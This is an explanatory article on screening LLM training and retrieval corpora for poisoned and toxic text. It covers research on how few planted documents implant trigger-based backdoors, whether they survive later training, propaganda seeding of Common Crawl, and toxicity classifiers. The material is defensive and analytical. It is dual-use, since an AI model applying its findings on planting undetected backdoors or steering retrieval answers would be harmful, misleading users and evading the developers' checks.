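# Screening training and retrieval data for poisoned and toxic content: methods and limits

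## What a corpus screen looks for

Large language models are programs that learn to produce text from patterns in very large amounts of existing text. A corpus is a collection of text that developers use to train such a model or to supply it with documents while it answers questions. People the developers don't know wrote most of the text in a large corpus. Some of that text is abusive, and some may be the result of data poisoning, which means planting or altering data so that a model trained on it, or reading it, behaves as the attacker wants.

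A screen is the set of scores, thresholds and rules that developers use to decide which items stay in a corpus before they use it. Many published screens deal with toxic text (text that is insulting, hateful or otherwise harmful) and rely on a toxicity score, a number that estimates how abusive or harmful a text is. The score comes from a word list, a classifier (a program trained to sort texts into categories) or a language model. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) read 55 technical reports on English-language models and sorted the filters they found into eight kinds, including word lists, toxicity classifiers, blacklists of web addresses, and taking text only from trusted sources. For ten models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, they found no mention of any such filter. Their search terms included "toxic", "bias" and "hate" but nothing about poisoning, so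 the survey doesn't show how many developers also look for planted data.

### Three kinds of corpus

A pretraining corpus is the web-scale text from which a model first learns. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Much of it comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly archives billions of web pages, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). Two teams publish their training data. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe a pool of 9 trillion tokens, of which they used up to 5.9 trillion. The corpus in *K2-V2* (2025) includes about 6.4 billion documents from Common Crawl, containing more than 3.5 trillion words, which would take one person about two hundred years to read at one document per second.

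Anyone who can put up a web page can try to get text into a pretraining corpus. One clear case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), found that the Common Crawl web archive held 37 articles from the network in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 English-language ones a year later. Developers filter and deduplicate what they take from the archive, so a page stored there may not reach a model. DFRLab also looked at Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, which had nearly 10,000 pages in Common Crawl, and could not get Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model, to reproduce any of its text. This is weak evidence that Meta excluded the pages, since a model does not memorise everything it trains on. Many pages from Glassbridge, a pro-China network, load their text through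 scripts that Common Crawl's crawler does not run, so the archive stored those pages without their text.

A fine-tuning corpus is the smaller set of examples used to adapt a pretrained model, for example to follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. Ettinger and colleagues used 2,152,112 prompts from 22 sources for the first fine-tuning stage of their Instruct model. More than 300,000 of those came from WildChat, a collection of conversations between members of the public and a chatbot. Three groups can add text to such a corpus: dataset creators, users whose conversations are included, and contractors whom developers pay to write examples. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out that an attacker could infiltrate those contractors, but that researchers have studied how practical this is less than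 they have studied the poisoning of web pages.

A retrieval corpus is the set of documents a system searches for material to give the model along with the user's question. A help-desk assistant may search a few thousand internal documents, while a chatbot with web search draws on whatever the search engine has indexed. Write access ranges from a handful of employees to anyone with a website.

Planted text can take effect quickly. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) includes the account of a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing an invented article that ranked him first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots were repeating it less than 24 hours later. Despite the title, so short a delay suggests that the chatbots found the article through live lookup rather than training, since base training alone took about 47 days for the larger Olmo 3 model.

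The remedy also depends on whether the text reaches the model through retrieval or training. An operator can block an offending website from retrieval as soon as somebody notices it. For planted text that a model has already learned, Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened one behaviour they had planted, although the rate varied with how they had mixed the poison into the training data. DFRLab's argument that only a full and expensive retraining removes such text therefore goes a little too far.

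### Four kinds of bad content

Toxic text is not always poison. Suppose a commenter on a cooking forum writes that anyone who puts ketchup on eggs is a moron with no taste. A word list that includes "moron" would flag this toxic comment, but its author had no interest in what a language model might learn from it.

A corpus screen looks for false claims planted to shift beliefs. Suppose thirty travel websites with a single owner all state politely that Lake Orrin (which does not exist) is the deepest lake in Europe, so that models will repeat the claim. Every page would get a toxicity score near zero. Real cases look similar on the surface. DFRLab traced an article from the Russian state outlet RT that spread a false story about biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times in 2023, and when the researchers gave Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening sentence,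 the model completed the article almost word for word. The test shows that the model had learned the text, but not whether a chatbot built on that model would assert the story in conversation.

*Backdoor examples.* A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. Suppose some of the gardening questions in a fine-tuning corpus contain the phrase "violet umbrella", and the answers to those questions are polite and correct but written in rhyme. A model that learns the pattern will rhyme when the phrase appears and write ordinary prose otherwise. Each example is acceptable on its own, and only the association between the phrase and the rhyme is unwanted. According to the survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), researchers have also used whole sentences and writing styles as text triggers.

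Souly and colleagues planted two fairly harmless behaviours of this sort during pretraining. In one, the trigger made the model produce gibberish, and 250 documents were enough to plant the behaviour. In the other, the trigger made the model switch from English to German. The usual measure of such a backdoor is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the poisoned model shows the planted behaviour. A careful attacker wants that rate to be high while the model behaves normally on everything else, so ordinary tests, which do not include the trigger, can miss the backdoor.

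A screen of retrieval data looks for passages written to steer an assistant's answer. For example, someone could add a page titled "Which printer should I order?" to a company's internal wiki and, in a helpful tone, recommend a brand they sell on the side. An assistant that retrieves the page may well repeat the recommendation. The page affects the answer without being used to train the model, so a search of the training data would not find it.

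A reader or a classifier can judge toxicity from the text alone, but whether a text is poison depends on who put it in the corpus and why, which the text may not show. Some of this information is in the text's provenance, the record of where it came from, who could change it and when. Toxicity scores don't use provenance, and blacklists of web addresses and lists of trusted sources use it only crudely.

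A poisoned text can also be toxic. In their fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues trained a model to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger was present, using poisoned examples that paired harmful questions with harmful answers. A toxicity screen might catch some of these. But the same corpus contained harmful questions followed by refusals, which a developer wants to keep because they teach the model to refuse. Ettinger and colleagues drew about 110,000 of their prompts from safety collections, which include harmful requests by design. A text with a high toxicity score in a fine-tuning corpus can therefore be part of an attack, an ordinary insult, or part of the model's safety training.

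### Scores and errors

Every method of screening a corpus produces some kind of score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the developer removes an item or sends it for review. In a hypothetical corpus of 1,000 documents, 10 of them bad, a screen might give each document a score between 0 and 1.

| Threshold | Bad documents flagged (of 10) | Good documents flagged (of 990) | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
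|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 | 9 | 60% | 0.9% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 9 | 99 | 90% | 10% | 8% |

The base rate is the share of bad items in the corpus before screening, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of bad items that the screen catches. The false-positive rate is the share of good items that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are bad. At the lower threshold, a reviewer would open 108 items to find 9 bad ones, a precision of about 8%.

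Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 catches three more bad documents but wrongly flags 90 more good ones. Which setting is better depends on the harm one missed document can do, which differs greatly between a rude comment and a backdoor example. Overall accuracy doesn't help in choosing, because a screen that flagged nothing would classify about 99% of these documents correctly while catching none of the bad ones. At the same recall and false-positive rate, precision is much lower when bad items are rarer, as planted documents in a web-scale corpus almost certainly are.

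Screens for poison also often use perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. If the model gives each successive token a one-in-twenty chance, on (geometric) average, the perplexity is 20. Gibberish scores higher than fluent prose, so a filter for high perplexity can catch a page of random characters but would miss the thirty pages about Lake Orrin.

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes to represent a text, so that similar texts have embeddings close together. Retrieval systems commonly use the distance between embeddings to choose which documents to return, and a screen can use it to find items that are unusually far from the rest of a corpus or suspiciously close to one another.

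### Who might plant data

State propaganda networks have left the most visible traces. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the Pravda network comprises about 150 sites and published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, most of them taken from Russian state media, officials and friendly influencers. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked chatbots about the network's claims and found that they echoed its narratives a third of the time. Because the questions were limited to those claims, the figure is weak evidence about chatbot answers in general. Researchers dispute the cause, since a chatbot may repeat a false claim simply because few other pages discuss it. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, July 2026) reports that the problem extends to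 outlets under European Union sanctions. Such citations usually come from live lookup, so the retrieval corpus is the first place to check.

TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes an online movement of activists who object to AI training and want to make future models less useful by feeding them misleading or corrupted material. One project, Poison Fountain, tries to get companies' web crawlers to collect such material. Its contributions would most resemble planted false claims, but they are meant to do general damage rather than instill a particular belief. It is unclear how much of this material survives the filtering of web text before training.

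Criminals would have a financial motive to poison data, for example to make an assistant recommend a fraudulent shop or write insecure code for a customer whose systems they plan to break into.

The last group, insiders, overlaps with the others. Futurism relays a claim from The Register, a technology news site, that the members of Poison Fountain work for major US AI companies. The claim rests on a single source. If it is right, some of the people with a motive to plant data also know how the screens work. An employee or contractor can also write directly to a fine-tuning corpus or an internal wiki, where a blacklist of web addresses would not catch the planted data.

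## Estimating how much poisoned data is enough

No screen catches everything, so a developer setting a screen's thresholds needs some idea of how much planted text would have to get through to change the model. Researchers have measured this amount either as a share of the corpus or as a number of documents, and a fixed share allows more documents as the corpus grows. Even a limit of one poisoned document in a million would allow 6,400 among the 6.4 billion Common Crawl documents in K2-V2's corpus.

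### Backdoors planted during pretraining

Souly and colleagues trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the values that training adjusts. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to make good use of computing power, so the training corpora ranged from about 12 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus.

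They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, to separate the effect of model size from that of corpus size, which would otherwise have increased together. That made 24 combinations, and they trained each with three random seeds (which vary the chance elements of training), for a total of 72 models.

To measure the gibberish backdoor, the team had each model continue 300 clean text excerpts, once with the trigger added and once without. They then subtracted the average per-token perplexity of the continuations without the trigger from that of the continuations with it. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text has visibly broken down by that point. This measures how garbled the average continuation is, not the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor worked.

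No model learned the backdoor from 100 poisoned documents, but models of every size learned it from 250 (about 420,000 tokens), and their perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training. The last column below gives the number of poisoned documents each model would have needed if the attack had required the same share of training data that worked for the smallest model.

| Parameters | Tokens of training text | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | Documents needed to keep the share at 0.0035% |
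|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

Someone who reasoned from shares would have overestimated the poison needed for the largest model by a factor of about 20.

The number of poisoned documents needed varied slightly with model size, according to training charts published by Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models began to produce gibberish after training on roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, while the 600-million-parameter model needed 150 to 250. If anything, larger models needed slightly fewer. With 250 documents, the smallest model also learned the backdoor later and more weakly than the others, with a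 final rise in perplexity of about 240, against 400 or more for the two largest. The charts suggest that 100 documents were nearly enough to backdoor the larger models, so it would be unwise to treat that number as safe.

Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution from extra clean text. But dilution looks weak even when model size is fixed. When they trained the 600-million-parameter model on half or double the usual amount of text, the backdoor still appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents. A likely reason is that ordinary documents don't contain the trigger, so reading more of them teaches the model nothing about what should follow it.

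The team added the poisoned documents to the training data without screening them. Each contained hundreds of random tokens, so a filter for high perplexity might have removed many of them. Therefore, 250 is the number of poisoned documents that must reach the model, and an attacker facing a working screen would have to plant more.

### A second behaviour

Gibberish is easy to teach, so Souly and colleagues also tested the backdoor that switches a model from English to German. They would have preferred to test one that makes a model comply with harmful requests. But a newly pretrained model has had no safety training and will often continue harmful text anyway, so that backdoor would have made no visible difference.

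To avoid full training runs, the researchers used Pythia, an open-source model whose developers published copies saved at many stages of training. They resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter version from a copy saved halfway through and varied the share of poisoned examples between 0.1% and 5%. After training on the same number of poisoned examples, the models had about the same attack success rate, whatever the share.

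The number of poisoned examples needed depended somewhat on how they were spread across batches, the groups of examples a model trains on at each step. When the team packed more poisoned examples into each batch, the attack took more of them in total. They suspect that a model has to take a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data, so extra examples in the same batch add less. A few hundred documents planted in a shuffled pretraining corpus would almost never share a batch, so an attacker would need fewer of them than if they were clustered.

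In another test, the team trained Pythia on batches of only poisoned text, starting from copies saved about a quarter of the way, halfway and almost all the way through training. The backdoor was strong after four batches in every case, so having trained on more clean text did not protect the model. At 1,024 sequences per batch, that is about 4,000 poisoned sequences. Packing them into a few batches wastes examples, so fewer might have been enough if the team had spread them out. Still, 4,000 is far more than 250, and there is no reason to expect the same number for every behaviour and every way of training.

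The poisoned Pythia was hard to tell from a clean one, scoring within one percentage point of it on eight standard tests of language ability.

### Fewer examples in fine-tuning

Planting a backdoor through fine-tuning takes fewer poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, on 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples, plus poisoned examples that taught it to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. The success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and barely changed with the amount of clean data.

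The team found the same pattern in GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. In the attack that makes the model switch to German, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to push the success rate above 80% at all three corpus sizes they tried (1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples). Ninety examples make up 9% of the smallest corpus and 0.09% of the largest.

They also looked for a formula that fits these results. For the Llama runs, leaving out a constant factor, it is

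S ≈ n^(−0.86^β)

where S is the attack success rate, n is the number of examples in the corpus and β is the number of poisoned ones. Each extra poisoned example makes 0.86^β smaller, which pulls S up towards its maximum. A larger n pulls S down, but only weakly. To keep S the same while n grows from 1,000 to 100,000, the attacker has to add between three and four poisoned examples. The team warns that other formulas could fit the same data, so the exact figure deserves little trust, but any good fit would have to be almost flat in n.

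The developer's training settings mattered far more than the size of the corpus. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the parameters. When Souly and colleagues cut it to a sixteenth in the GPT-3.5-turbo runs, the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% attack success rate rose from 20 to 90. The order of the data also mattered. Poisoned examples worked best when spread evenly through the corpus, and had almost no effect when they all came at the start and the model then trained on 100,000 clean examples.

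A developer could take this as a reason to use low learning rates and to finish training on clean data. But a low learning rate also slows the learning the developer wants, and finishing on clean data requires data the developer already trusts.

### Whether the poison survives later training

Most people use a model only after post-training, the fine-tuning and related stages that turn it into a chatbot, so a backdoor that post-training removes would do little damage. The evidence is least settled on whether backdoors survive it.

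In the Pythia runs of Souly and colleagues, further clean training weakened the German backdoor roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each further drop took much longer than the last. Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Just after poisoning, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes activated it too, but this soon stopped, so a tester trying suspicious phrases would be less likely to find the backdoor.

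A small test of post-training had a stronger effect. The team trained models that had the German backdoor to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples brought GPT-3.5-turbo's attack success rate below 30%, and similar training brought Pythia's close to zero. But this training targeted the behaviour the team had planted, and a developer who didn't know about the backdoor could do that only by luck. Souly and colleagues say they did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training.

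The best evidence on that point comes from an older paper, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024). Zhang, Rando and colleagues pretrained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, and poisoned 0.1% of the tokens. They then put every model through two common stages of post-training: supervised fine-tuning, which trains on examples of good answers, and direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. They tried four attacks.

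| Planted behaviour | Trigger | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Produce gibberish | Yes | Persisted, on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeat the text of the prompt, which may be private | Yes | Persisted, and leaked more than a hand-written attack on models above 1 billion parameters |
| Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable increase in unsafe answers |
| Prefer one product, or assert a false comparison | No | Persisted as a consistent bias |

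The last attack most closely resembles the false claims that propaganda networks plant. Zhang and colleagues wrote questions about 50 pairs of products and 50 pairs of facts, and planted answers that always favoured one side of each pair. They kept some of the questions out of training and used them to test whether the model gave the planted answer a higher probability than its rival. One 7-billion-parameter model told users that California is larger than Texas. Because the attack needs no trigger, the bias can affect anyone who asks about the subject.

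The failure of the harmful-request attack is only partly reassuring, because the trigger still changed the models' behavior and often made their text incoherent. Zhang and colleagues think their models may have been too weak to learn such a complex pattern, as each had trained on only about 5% of the full OLMo corpus. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) had found that safety training did not remove backdoors from their models, but those models were larger, and they had planted the backdoors through fine-tuning after pretraining. It is unclear which of these differences explains why the results differed.

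### Earlier results as shares

Zhang and colleagues reported the amount of poisoned data as a percentage of the training data. They trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so a given percentage was always the same amount of text, and their results can't show which of the two matters. Their 0.1% is 100 million tokens, more than 200 times what Souly and colleagues needed.

Zhang and colleagues then trained further models to find how little gibberish poison the attack needed. It clearly worked, and survived post-training, at rates of 0.001% (1 million tokens) and above. The next rate down was 0.0001% (100,000 tokens). Souly and colleagues' attack failed with about 170,000 tokens and succeeded with about 420,000. Both thresholds could therefore be a few hundred thousand tokens, although the two teams used documents of different lengths and Zhang and colleagues measured the effect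 after post-training. Zhang and colleagues' 2024 result is compatible with the attack needing a fixed amount of poison rather than a fixed percentage.

Whether poisoned data is measured as a share of the corpus or as a number of documents also affects how practical an attack seems. Zhang and colleagues argued that poisoning 0.1% of a corpus is realistic, citing Wikipedia. Carlini and colleagues had estimated that an attacker could alter at least 6.5% of Wikipedia's text as it appears in training data, and Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the OLMo corpus, so an attacker could poison up to about 0.27% of that corpus this way. Olmo 3 was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, so 0.1% would be up to 5.9 billion tokens, far more than most attackers could hope to place. If a fixed number of documents is enough, corpus size mostly stops being an obstacle.

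Anthropic is more cautious about what this means for attackers. Writing 250 documents takes less effort than writing millions, but attackers were mostly limited by the difficulty of getting any of their text into a particular training corpus. An attacker who was guaranteed one page in the corpus could always have made that page longer.

The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* summarises an experiment that Alber and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. When medical misinformation made up 0.001% of a training corpus, harmful completions in response to adversarial prompts (questions designed to draw out bad answers) increased by 4.8%. Scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. Alber and colleagues also built a check that compares a model's answers with a database of medical knowledge. It caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, but it would not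 remove misinformation from the corpus.

An increase of 4.8% is modest compared with a backdoor that works on nearly every triggered prompt. One difference is that the model may also train on thousands of accurate pages that contradict a false claim about a drug. For false claims like this, the poison's share of the text *on the topic* may matter more than its share of the whole corpus or the number of poisoned documents. That is a conjecture, and results at a single poison rate of 0.001% can't confirm it. If it is right, the most exposed subjects are obscure ones like Lake Orrin, where no accurate page would contradict the thirty travel sites.

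### Loss of quality and the power law

Besides planting backdoors, bad data can make a model slightly worse at everything, and for this effect its share of the training data is the more natural measure. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with different shares of poison. For each poisoned model, they trained a clean one with the same design, amount of text and training schedule, then compared the perplexity of the two on clean text that neither had seen. Lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better.

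Their measure of damage is the relative increase in perplexity, written Δ:

Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of the clean model) − 1

If the clean model has a perplexity of 20 and the poisoned one 21, Δ is 0.05, or 5%. Halder and colleagues found that Δ follows an approximate power law,

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

in which ε is the share of tokens that are poisoned, C sets the overall size of the damage and the exponent a determines how fast the damage changes with the share. For someone who runs a screen, the exponent gives the benefit of removing part of the poison. Suppose a screen removes 90% of it. With an exponent of 1, the damage also falls by 90%. With an exponent of 2 it falls by 99%, and with an exponent of 0.5 by only 68%. The lower the exponent, the more harm the last traces of bad data do.

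Ordinary theory predicts an exponent of 2, meaning that damage grows as the square of the poison share. For example, if a model has one parameter, clean data favour the value 0, poisoned data favour the value 1, and the error is the squared distance from the favoured value, then training on data with a poison share of ε settles on the value ε. The error on clean data is ε², so doubling the poison quadruples the damage. Halder and colleagues prove that the same holds far more generally, provided that the loss changes smoothly with the poison share and the clean model sits at a bowl-shaped minimum of the loss. A little poison then moves the parameters a distance proportional to ε, and the damage grows as the square of that distance.

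The exponents they measured were not whole numbers, so one of these assumptions must fail. Their explanation starts from rare but informative examples. Imagine a training method that clips every example beyond some cut-off τ. With a higher cut-off, the method loses less of what the rare clean examples teach, and this loss shrinks as τ^(−β). But poison also gets more influence, and the distortion from it grows as ε × τ^γ. The positive numbers β and γ describe how fast the two effects change. The best compromise is a cut-off at which they are about equal:

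τ^(−β) = ε × τ^γ, which gives τ = ε^(−1/(β+γ))

At that cut-off, both errors are proportional to ε^(β/(β+γ)). The damage is again the square of the error, so

a = 2β ÷ (β + γ)

If β and γ are equal, the exponent is 1. If the rare examples hardly matter, β is very large and the exponent returns to 2.

Developers don't choose such a cut-off when training a language model, but Halder and colleagues argue that stopping training after a limited time has a similar effect, because the model has not yet learned the patterns that take longest to learn. This argument rests on assumptions about real models that they have not proved. The exponent they measured also changed during training, and by the end both it and C were higher for larger models, so no single value of a applies to every corpus.

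In a simplified, exactly solvable model, the exponent also depended on how much clean data there was for each feature the model had to learn. Plentiful clean examples diluted the poison, but when each feature had only a few, one poisoned example could outweigh them all. In one version of the model, the exponent was either 1 or 0.5 depending on the amount of clean data per feature.

Halder and colleagues used higher poison rates than the backdoor studies did, and they say that the law may not hold for very small shares, but extrapolating it gives a sense of scale. If poisoning 1% of the tokens raises perplexity by 5% and the exponent is 1, then the 0.00016% that was enough to backdoor Souly and colleagues' largest model would raise perplexity by 0.0008%, too little for an ordinary evaluation to detect. With an exponent of 0.5, the rise would be about 0.06%, still very small. The same 250 documents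 can thus plant a working backdoor without visibly affecting a model's general quality.

The experiments did not test the share of bad data against the count the way Souly and colleagues did, and the changes during training show that share alone doesn't determine the damage. But the two results don't conflict. General quality is an average over all the text a model handles, so clean data compete with bad data everywhere, whereas almost no clean data compete with the poisoned examples that contain a trigger.

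### Planning for a number of documents

A developer can reasonably limit general junk, such as spam or garbled pages, to a percentage of the corpus. For backdoors, the evidence supports planning for a fixed number of documents, whatever the size of the corpus. That number is a few hundred in pretraining and can be a few dozen in fine-tuning. Both figures come from tests of simple behaviours, and the largest pretrained model had 13 billion parameters. Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that produce insecure code or bypass safety training. It is unclear whether the number stays constant for these behaviours or for much larger models. A developer should therefore treat 250 documents as the number needed for an easy attack, and should not assume that a smaller number is harmless.

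Counting documents is also imprecise, because one long web page may supply many training sequences. It makes sense to count tokens and sequences from each source as well as files. Counting is of little use for a retrieval corpus, where a single well-placed page may be enough for an attack to succeed.

If an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, a developer can work out how good a screen has to be. Suppose an attacker plants 1,000 documents in a pretraining corpus. A screen with 90% recall misses 100 of them, which was too few for the attack to work in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. A screen with 75% recall misses 250, which was enough. The size of the corpus doesn't affect this calculation, but it does affect how many clean documents are wrongly flagged. A screen with a false-positive rate of 0.1% wrongly flags about 1,000 documents in a corpus of one million, and about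 6.4 million in a corpus of 6.4 billion. In the larger corpus, the 900 planted documents caught at 90% recall would be mixed in with those 6.4 million.

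## Scoring text for toxicity

The 6.4 billion Common Crawl documents in K2-V2's corpus average about 550 words each. A scorer that took a hundredth of a second per document would need about two years to score them all on one processor. Developers spread the work over many machines, but the computation required still limits which scorers they can run on a whole corpus. The main kinds, in order of increasing computation, are word lists, fastText classifiers, classifiers built on embeddings, and guard models, which are language models that check a text against a written list of harms.

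### Word lists

A word list needs no training. People compile it, and a program marks whether each sentence contains a listed term. Matching words takes so little computation that ordinary processors can screen billions of documents.

Two word lists, Shutterstock and HateBase, come up often in this research. The Shutterstock list is mainly sexual vocabulary, and Google used it to filter C4, the web corpus behind its T5 model. HateBase is a collection of slurs, and researchers often use a shorter version focused on racist and misogynist terms. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran both lists on samples from Common Crawl. The five most frequent matches included "sex" and "nude" for Shutterstock, and "slave", "of white" and "married to" for HateBase. A sentence saying that a senator is married to a lawyer would therefore count as hateful, as would a sentence about a slave in a history book. Both lists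 also miss insults that contain none of their terms.

### fastText classifiers

fastText, which researchers at Facebook published in 2016, looks up a list of numbers for each word in a text, averages the lists and applies a simple formula to the result. It takes little account of word order. Its attraction is speed. As *Perplexed by Quality* (2022) explains, deep learning models usually classify better but need far more time and computation.

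The team behind Dolma, an open corpus of three trillion tokens, trained two fastText classifiers, one for hate and one for sexual or obscene text, on online comments that people had labelled for toxicity. The comments came from a public dataset by Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. The team ran the classifiers on sentences from Common Crawl and removed every sentence that scored above a threshold (*Dolma*, 2024).

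The score runs from 0 to 1 and estimates how likely a sentence is to belong with the comments labelled toxic. Most sentences scored close to 0 or 1. A threshold of 0.4 removed between 5.5% and 7.3% of the text, and a threshold of 0.0004 removed between 29.1% and 34.9%. Small test models generally did better with the lower threshold, but the team chose 0.4 because the lower one would have left too little text. The scores are useful for ranking sentences, but a score of 0.2 doesn't mean that a sentence is half as harmful as one that scores 0.4.

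The same team judged that a neural detector of personal data would be impractical on a corpus of this size and used pattern-matching rules instead. fastText needed little enough computation to run on every sentence.

### Classifiers built on embeddings

A classifier that takes an embedding as input can use more context, because the language model that produces the embedding processes the words together. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes such a filter for Apertus, a family of open models from Switzerland. The filter uses XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, to turn each document into an embedding, and a small two-layer network to turn the embedding into a toxicity score. The team trained a separate network for each of nine languages.

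Embedding the text takes almost all the computation. The base version of XLM-RoBERTa has about 280 million parameters, so it needs far more computation than fastText but far less than a guard model. It accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, so developers have to cut or split longer pages. Other classifiers can reuse the embeddings with little extra processing.

Most of the training examples came from a labelled collection that *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) introduced. Its labels cover bias about race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion and ability, as well as violence and abuse. The Apertus team counted a text as toxic if it scored above zero on any of these. The collection's creators had found that existing classifiers scored older writing poorly, giving very high toxicity scores to literary passages and Bible verses. Some text that wasn't in English also received very high scores.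 They suspected that the archaic language was unlike anything in the classifiers' training data.

Toxic examples were scarce, so the Apertus team discarded clean ones until each training set was half toxic. This changes what a score means. Suppose a classifier is accurate on a half-toxic collection, and a document gets the score s. In a corpus with base rate b, the odds that the document is toxic are

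odds = s/(1 − s) × b/(1 − b)

If a classifier calibrated on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic documents gives a document a score of 0.9, and 1% of the documents being screened are toxic, the odds that the document is toxic are 9 × 1/99, or 1 to 11. That is a probability of about 8%, rather than 90%.

Other developers fine-tune the whole language model instead of adding a small network to it. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) describes fine-tuning DeBERTaV3 on 320,000 of Jigsaw's labelled comments to imitate Perspective API, Jigsaw's scoring service. On 50,000 Common Crawl documents, the model's scores and Perspective API's had a correlation of 0.8. The paper calls this high agreement, but a correlation across all documents doesn't show how often the two would flag the same ones, which is what matters for screening.

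### Guard models

Developers train guard models mainly to check what people ask a chatbot and what it answers. Researchers have also tried Llama Guard 3 from Meta, Qwen3Guard from Alibaba, and the research model MD-Judge on web text. MD-Judge applies 66 risk categories, and Llama Guard 3 applies 14 from Meta's usage policy. All three models return a label such as "safe" or "unsafe", usually with the categories involved, and Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial". A developer who needs a score can use the probability the model assigns to "unsafe".

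A text's toxicity label depends heavily on how broad the categories are. According to OVHcloud's *Detect harmful texts with an AI safeguard*, Qwen3Guard's category of "unethical acts" includes insults, stereotypes, threats, defamation, extremism and some kinds of misinformation, so two sentences in that category may have very little in common.

Each of the three models has roughly 8 billion parameters. As a rule of thumb, reading a token takes about a third of the computation of training on it. One pass of an 8-billion-parameter guard model over a corpus therefore takes about a third of the computation of pretraining a model of that size on the corpus, or about 4% of the computation of pretraining a 70-billion-parameter model. That might be practical. Scoring each sentence separately takes much more computation, because the model has to read the list of harms every time. If the list takes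 400 tokens and the sentence 25, the model reads 17 times as much text as the sentence alone, unless the software stores the computation for the list and reuses it.

### From sentence scores to a document score

Many toxicity scorers work best on a sentence or short comment, but developers often have to keep or remove whole documents. Two simple ways to combine the sentence scores are to take their mean or their maximum, and these can lead to opposite decisions about the same document. The example below uses a lower threshold for the mean because it is usually lower than the maximum.

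| Document | Sentence scores | Mean (remove above 0.3) | Maximum (remove above 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town history that quotes one insult | 39 sentences at 0.02, one at 0.95 | 0.04, keep | 0.95, remove |
| Short, sneering forum post | 10 sentences at 0.45 | 0.45, remove | 0.45, keep |

Scoring a document by its maximum sentence score also wrongly removes more long documents than short ones. If a classifier wrongly gives a high score to one clean sentence in 200, and these errors are independent, a rule based on the maximum would remove 18% of clean documents with 40 sentences and 87% of those with 400. With a mean, a long document can contain a few very abusive sentences and still pass. A compromise is to score documents by the share of sentences above a threshold and also remove any document with several very high scores.

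The Dolma team avoided the problem by deleting sentences rather than documents. This keeps the rest of the page, but it can remove a quotation and leave the reply to it. The Apertus team scored one embedding per document. A single insult in a long page probably changes the embedding only slightly, so the score is likely to be closer to a mean than to a maximum.

### Fixed thresholds and fixed shares

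The Dolma team set a fixed threshold, so the amount of text removed depended on the corpus. A developer can instead choose what share to remove and set the threshold to match. *DataComp-LM* (2024) did this when filtering for quality, and Hernández-Cano and colleagues did it for toxicity, removing the 5% of documents with the highest scores in each language.

A fixed share has an advantage when a screen covers several languages. Scores from separately trained classifiers aren't on the same scale, and even one service can score the same insult very differently in two languages. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) cites a case where Perspective API gave an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. With a single threshold of 0.8, a screen would remove the English word and keep the Hindi one.

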